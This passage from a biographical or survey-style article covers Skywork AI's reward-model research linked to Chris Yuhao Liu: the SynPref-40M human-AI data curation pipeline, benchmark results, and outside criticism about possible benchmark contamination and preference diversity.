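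Other developers quickly adopted the data and models. By the time of the 2025 paper, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data, directly or indirectly. Ai2, the research institute behind RewardBench, lists v0.2 among the training data for a 70-billion-parameter reward model released with the benchmark's second version. Liu and colleagues saw this concentration as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. Because many of the leading models were trained on variations of one dataset, any weakness in it could affect them all.

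### Judges, reasoning and coding

Liu also co-authored four other Skywork projects in this period, none as first author. The first was Skywork-Critic, a pair of LLM judges released in September 2024. Liang Zhao led the project, and Liu is third of five authors. According to Skywork AI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*, special training raised Llama 3.1 70B's RewardBench score as a judge from 84.0 to 93.3. That was the best result for a judge at the time, but only 0.8 points above the 8B reward model.

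Skywork-Critic was less reliable when it rated one response at a time. Given the wrong answer to the apple problem, it pointed out the mistake but still gave the answer four out of five. Skywork AI also said it had checked that the training data contained nothing from the RewardBench test set. But that data included Preference 80K v0.1, so the check missed the overlapping prompts that were found in it the following month.

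The next project dealt with multi-step reasoning. When a language model solves a math problem, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jiacai Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Direct Advantage Policy Optimization (DAPO), which is unrelated to the ByteDance method with the same abbreviation.

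The method first trains a critic, a separate model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. For training data, the team had the language model finish each partial solution 16 times and counted the successes. If 12 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.75. The trained critic then compares possible next steps. If three candidates have estimated chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and their advantages are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Training then makes steps with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because the critic is finished before this stage begins, the two models don't have to keep adjusting to each other, which is a common source of instability.

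With only 7,500 training problems, the method raised the scores of all seven language models tested on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.4% to 53.6%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, rose from 83.4% to 84.9%. Results on other tests were less consistent, and Llama's score on Minerva Math, for example, fell by 2.9 points. *DAPO* (Jiacai Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at NeurIPS, changes the name to Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization and lists Chris Yuhao Liu as "Chris Liu".

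*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Jiacai Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes applying reinforcement learning to models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Programs checked the models' answers to determine the reward. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score on two math competitions and a coding benchmark rose from 57.8% to 72.8%.

Their main finding was that test results were generally worse when entropy collapsed faster, meaning that the model's next-word predictions became so concentrated that it stopped producing different solutions. Reusing the same batch of responses for several updates sped up the collapse, while generating new responses for every update slowed it. Liu and his colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because it held back later progress. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when there is no learned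 reward model to exploit.

*Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, June 2025) also examined how much training data helps, this time for agents that repair software. The team collected 146,568 candidate tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a known fix and tests. Only 23,389 of the projects' old versions installed automatically, and 10,169 tasks passed the final checks. The team excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it used for evaluation.

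Zeng and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,209 successful attempts at these tasks. It solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem and 47.0% with extra computation at test time. Performance kept rising as they added training examples and had not leveled off when the examples ran out.

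## Skywork-Reward-V2 and its 40 million preference pairs, 2025 to 2026

Skywork AI released its second generation of reward models on 4 July 2025. The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They differ from the first generation in their data. Liu and colleagues gathered a pool of 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, and developed a method for separating good pairs from bad ones. The paper's corresponding authors are Liang Zeng and Yang Liu. It appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

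### Why the team worked on data

Liu and colleagues suspected that open reward models had stopped improving, despite rising RewardBench scores, because of poor training data. New loss functions had not helped. Among models based on Gemma 2 27B, every version with a modified loss had a lower average across seven benchmarks than Skywork's plain v0.2 model.

Adding more data did not help. Liu's team trained a reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, then one on all of them together. The best single dataset produced an average score of 69.4, and the combination produced 68.9. When the team inspected public pairs, it found no clear preference in many of them. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses requested clarification in slightly different words.

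SynPref-40M consists of the same kind of material, taken from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. More than 95% are in English, and about 73% concern coding or requests for information. The team first tried generating new responses to the prompts but could not afford to do so at this scale, so they had to get better labels from the existing pairs.

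### Stage 1: people label some pairs and guide the judges

Before anyone labels a pair, a language model describes it. The description gives the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a good response should contain and how to judge this case. Human annotators then check the description and choose the better response. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may also consult other language models, but they make the final decision themselves. The team calls the resulting labels "gold" and those made by LLM judges "silver".

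Stage 1 starts from the cleaned Preference 80K and runs for eight rounds. In each round, the team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold ones. For every gold pair, the test gives a probability p that the chosen response wins. The pipeline then searches the unlabeled pool for k pairs with similar conversations and descriptions:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

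A gold pair that the reward model orders wrongly therefore brings in eight new pairs. If p is 0.8, the formula gives 1.6, which rounds up to 2. If p is 0.95, it gives 0.4, which rounds up to 1, so even a pair the model orders confidently brings in one new pair. The number drops from eight to four once p passes 0.5, which concentrates the labeling on the model's errors.

LLM judges label the new pairs. Each judge's prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples, so human decisions guide its labels. The judges receive the two responses in random order and answer several times, and the pipeline combines their votes. The new labels then feed into the next round. By the end of Stage 1, the team had collected just under a million pairs.

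### Stage 2: reward models sort the rest

Stage 2 processes tens of millions of pairs without human labeling. It uses the best reward model from Stage 1 and a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. LLM judges, again with gold examples in their prompts, relabel a pair only when the best model disagrees with its existing label. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the gold model agrees with its original label and either the best model or the judges do too.

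This left 26 million pairs, on which the team trained seven of the eight models. For the eighth, an experimental version called 40M, they also used pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The reasoning is that swapping the responses corrects a pair that was labeled the wrong way round.

People who checked a random sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the team used the first-generation 8B model as the filter instead, agreement was 69% and 57%.

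### How much the human labels contributed

To measure the value of human guidance, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds without it, using only the reward model and LLM judges. They used an early version of the data and stopped before Stage 2. These are the average benchmark scores after the last round:

| Training data | Filtered pairs | Filtered and reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
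| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Unfiltered data gave a score of 72.2. Most of the full method's advantage therefore depends on people. Part of it comes from reversing discarded pairs, which added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. This makes sense because reversing a label helps only when the original was wrong.

However, the "human guidance" includes much help from machines. In another experiment, the team started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and compared three ways of labeling more data. Annotators who saw only the conversation and responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding the descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and leading language models, raised it to 74.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain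 from unaided annotators may be noise. The team also found language models more reliable than its annotators on math and coding. The experiments support combining people with strong tools, but they don't measure the people's contribution separately.

The human effort was small for a dataset of this size. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost about $80,000 at most. The low cost makes the method attractive to other developers, but the judgments of a few people, working from one set of guidelines, influenced the sorting of all 40 million pairs.

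Data quality mattered more than volume. A reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, already beat the best earlier open model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data brought no improvement.

### Benchmark results

Five of the seven benchmarks were published within months of the first Skywork models, and they either are harder than the original RewardBench or test different things (PPE counts as two because it tests preference and correctness separately). The newest is from 2025. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2026) used new human prompts instead of reusing those from older tests, and examined how scores relate to results in best-of-N sampling and RLHF.

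The table compares the two 8B models based on Llama 3.1 to INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The last column combines the votes of all the LLM judges that the team lists as annotators.

| Benchmark | What it tests | INF-ORM 70B | V2 8B | V2 8B-40M | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of several responses | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
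| PPE Preference | Agreement with people's votes on chatbot answers | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Finding answers that are verifiably right | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | Noticing small errors despite differences in style | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | Telling right from wrong answers to hard questions | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
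| Average | | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

Even the 1.7B model averaged 75.2, more than the 70B model. The improvement was especially large in judging responses without being misled by their style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong response is better presented, the first-generation 27B model was right 42.1% of the time, worse than chance, while the new 8B model was right 86.5% of the time. The 8B model scored lower than the 70B model, 81.2 to 86.2, on the RewardBench 2 category of questions with several equally good answers.

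The LLM judges' average of 86.0 makes the results less surprising. The V2 8B model performs about as well as the judges whose labels it learned from, at a tiny fraction of their running cost. But 86.0 probably overstates how good the original judges were. The team's list of judges includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in August 2025, a month after the reward models, so those two can't have labeled the reward models' training data.

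Liu and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with human labels on an internal test set. The V2 8B model agreed 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the team made the test set, its labels may follow the same guidelines as the training data, which would favor the Skywork model. Both competing models were also old by the March 2026 revision.

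### Doubts about contamination

The most detailed criticism came within weeks of the release. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found it suspicious that one small model had made huge gains on seven benchmarks that correlate poorly with one another. Wang is well informed but not neutral, as first author of the paper on HelpSteer2, a competing preference dataset that Skywork had used for its first-generation reward models.

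The team had removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. In the revised paper, they report a stricter search for runs as short as five words, which also covered the responses. A language model classified all the new matches as harmless common phrases. Such searches find copied text, but as Zhilin Wang pointed out, they can miss a paraphrased question or a shuffled list of options.

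Zhilin Wang therefore tested the models indirectly. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, so Zhilin Wang removed it, along with the repeated letters in the responses, and scored the models again:

| Model | Original | Without repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
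| V2 Llama 3.1 8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First-generation 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First-generation 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

A drop of about five points in every model might only mean that the repeated letters make an answer easier to identify. The 40M model's drop is much larger, equivalent to 21 questions compared with seven for its sibling model, which suggests that the reversed pairs taught it to rely on the format. The drop doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data, which Zhilin Wang calls possible but not definite. But it is a good reason to trust the 40M model's extra 2.8 points less than the rest of the improvement.

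Zhilin Wang also suggested that Llama 3.1 might have contributed to the contamination, because Qwen3 8B averaged 6.5 points lower after training on the same data. But Liu and colleagues later trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the curated pairs and got an average of 82.8, so Llama is not the only base model that does well with them.

Outside researchers could settle most of these questions with the data. Zhilin Wang wrote in July 2025 that Skywork had not released SynPref-40M and had no plans to. In the March 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues say they "release" the models but only "collect and curate" the dataset, although they also describe license and attribution files that would be useful for a release. No later release is known. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is an open dataset of more than 40,000 human-labeled samples. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench,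 about the same as Skywork's Qwen3 8B model.

### Do the new models train better language models?

The first version of the paper contained no RLHF experiments, another of Zhilin Wang's objections. The revision includes some. The team trained two language models with different reward models and averaged their scores on four chat benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
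| RL with first-generation 8B, v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with first-generation 27B, v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| RL with V2 Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new reward models produced better results with both language models. But LLM judges score these benchmarks and also labeled most of the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning the preferences of such judges.

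An independent experiment gave a less favorable result. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained language models to reason before answering everyday requests, and used a reward model to score the answers. Most of their experiments used the first-generation 8B reward model. In one of those experiments, a version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.4 on WildBench, a chat benchmark, compared with 46.2 for GPT-4o.

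Bhaskar and colleagues then repeated one experiment with two other reward models. The new Skywork model raised the average on three chat benchmarks from 35.4 to 39.0, but accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a revised test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 47.7%. Without the reasoning step, the chat average rose by 1.0 point and the MMLU-Redux score fell by 5.6 points. They conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while preserving other abilities. Scores on two other tests did rise, but the 14-point loss on general knowledge is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

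Their results also show that benchmark averages poorly predict how well a reward model works in training. ArmoRM averages 67.4 on the seven reward-model benchmarks, the first-generation 8B model 69.1 and its V2 successor 85.8. The corresponding chat scores in this experiment were 14.8, 35.4 and 39.0. Moving from ArmoRM to the first-generation model therefore added 1.7 points on the benchmarks and 20.6 in chat, while moving from that model to V2 added 16.7 and 3.6. This is only one training setup, but it suggests that developers should test a new reward model in their own pipeline before replacing an older one.

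Skywork AI said in its July 2025 press release that people had downloaded the first-generation models and their data from Hugging Face more than 750,000 times. The company also predicted that reward models would become a "compass" for AI systems, helping to align them with human values.

### Whose preferences?

The main limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper is that people's preferences differ and often conflict, so a single reward model may not capture them and may favor certain kinds of response. They report that annotators often struggled to decide which response was better, even with detailed guidelines. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting.

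People may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. The team treats the model as an approximation and tries to reduce such conflicts in the data. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. This makes training more consistent, but it removes disagreement instead of representing it. The team acknowledges that its guidelines may miss minority preferences and that it did not verify the reversed pairs thoroughly.

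People often disagree even in carefully labeled data. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of the responses. Their reward model produces a range of possible scores for each response, and the scores split into separate groups more often when people disagree more.

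Their best model averages 66.2 across six benchmark scores. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model has the highest average in their table, 76.9, more than a year after its release. They took most of the comparison scores from Liu and colleagues, so the table doesn't independently confirm Skywork's results, and it isn't a full survey of newer models. The benchmarks also mostly treat one response as right and the others as wrong, so a model gets little credit for recognizing that people disagree.
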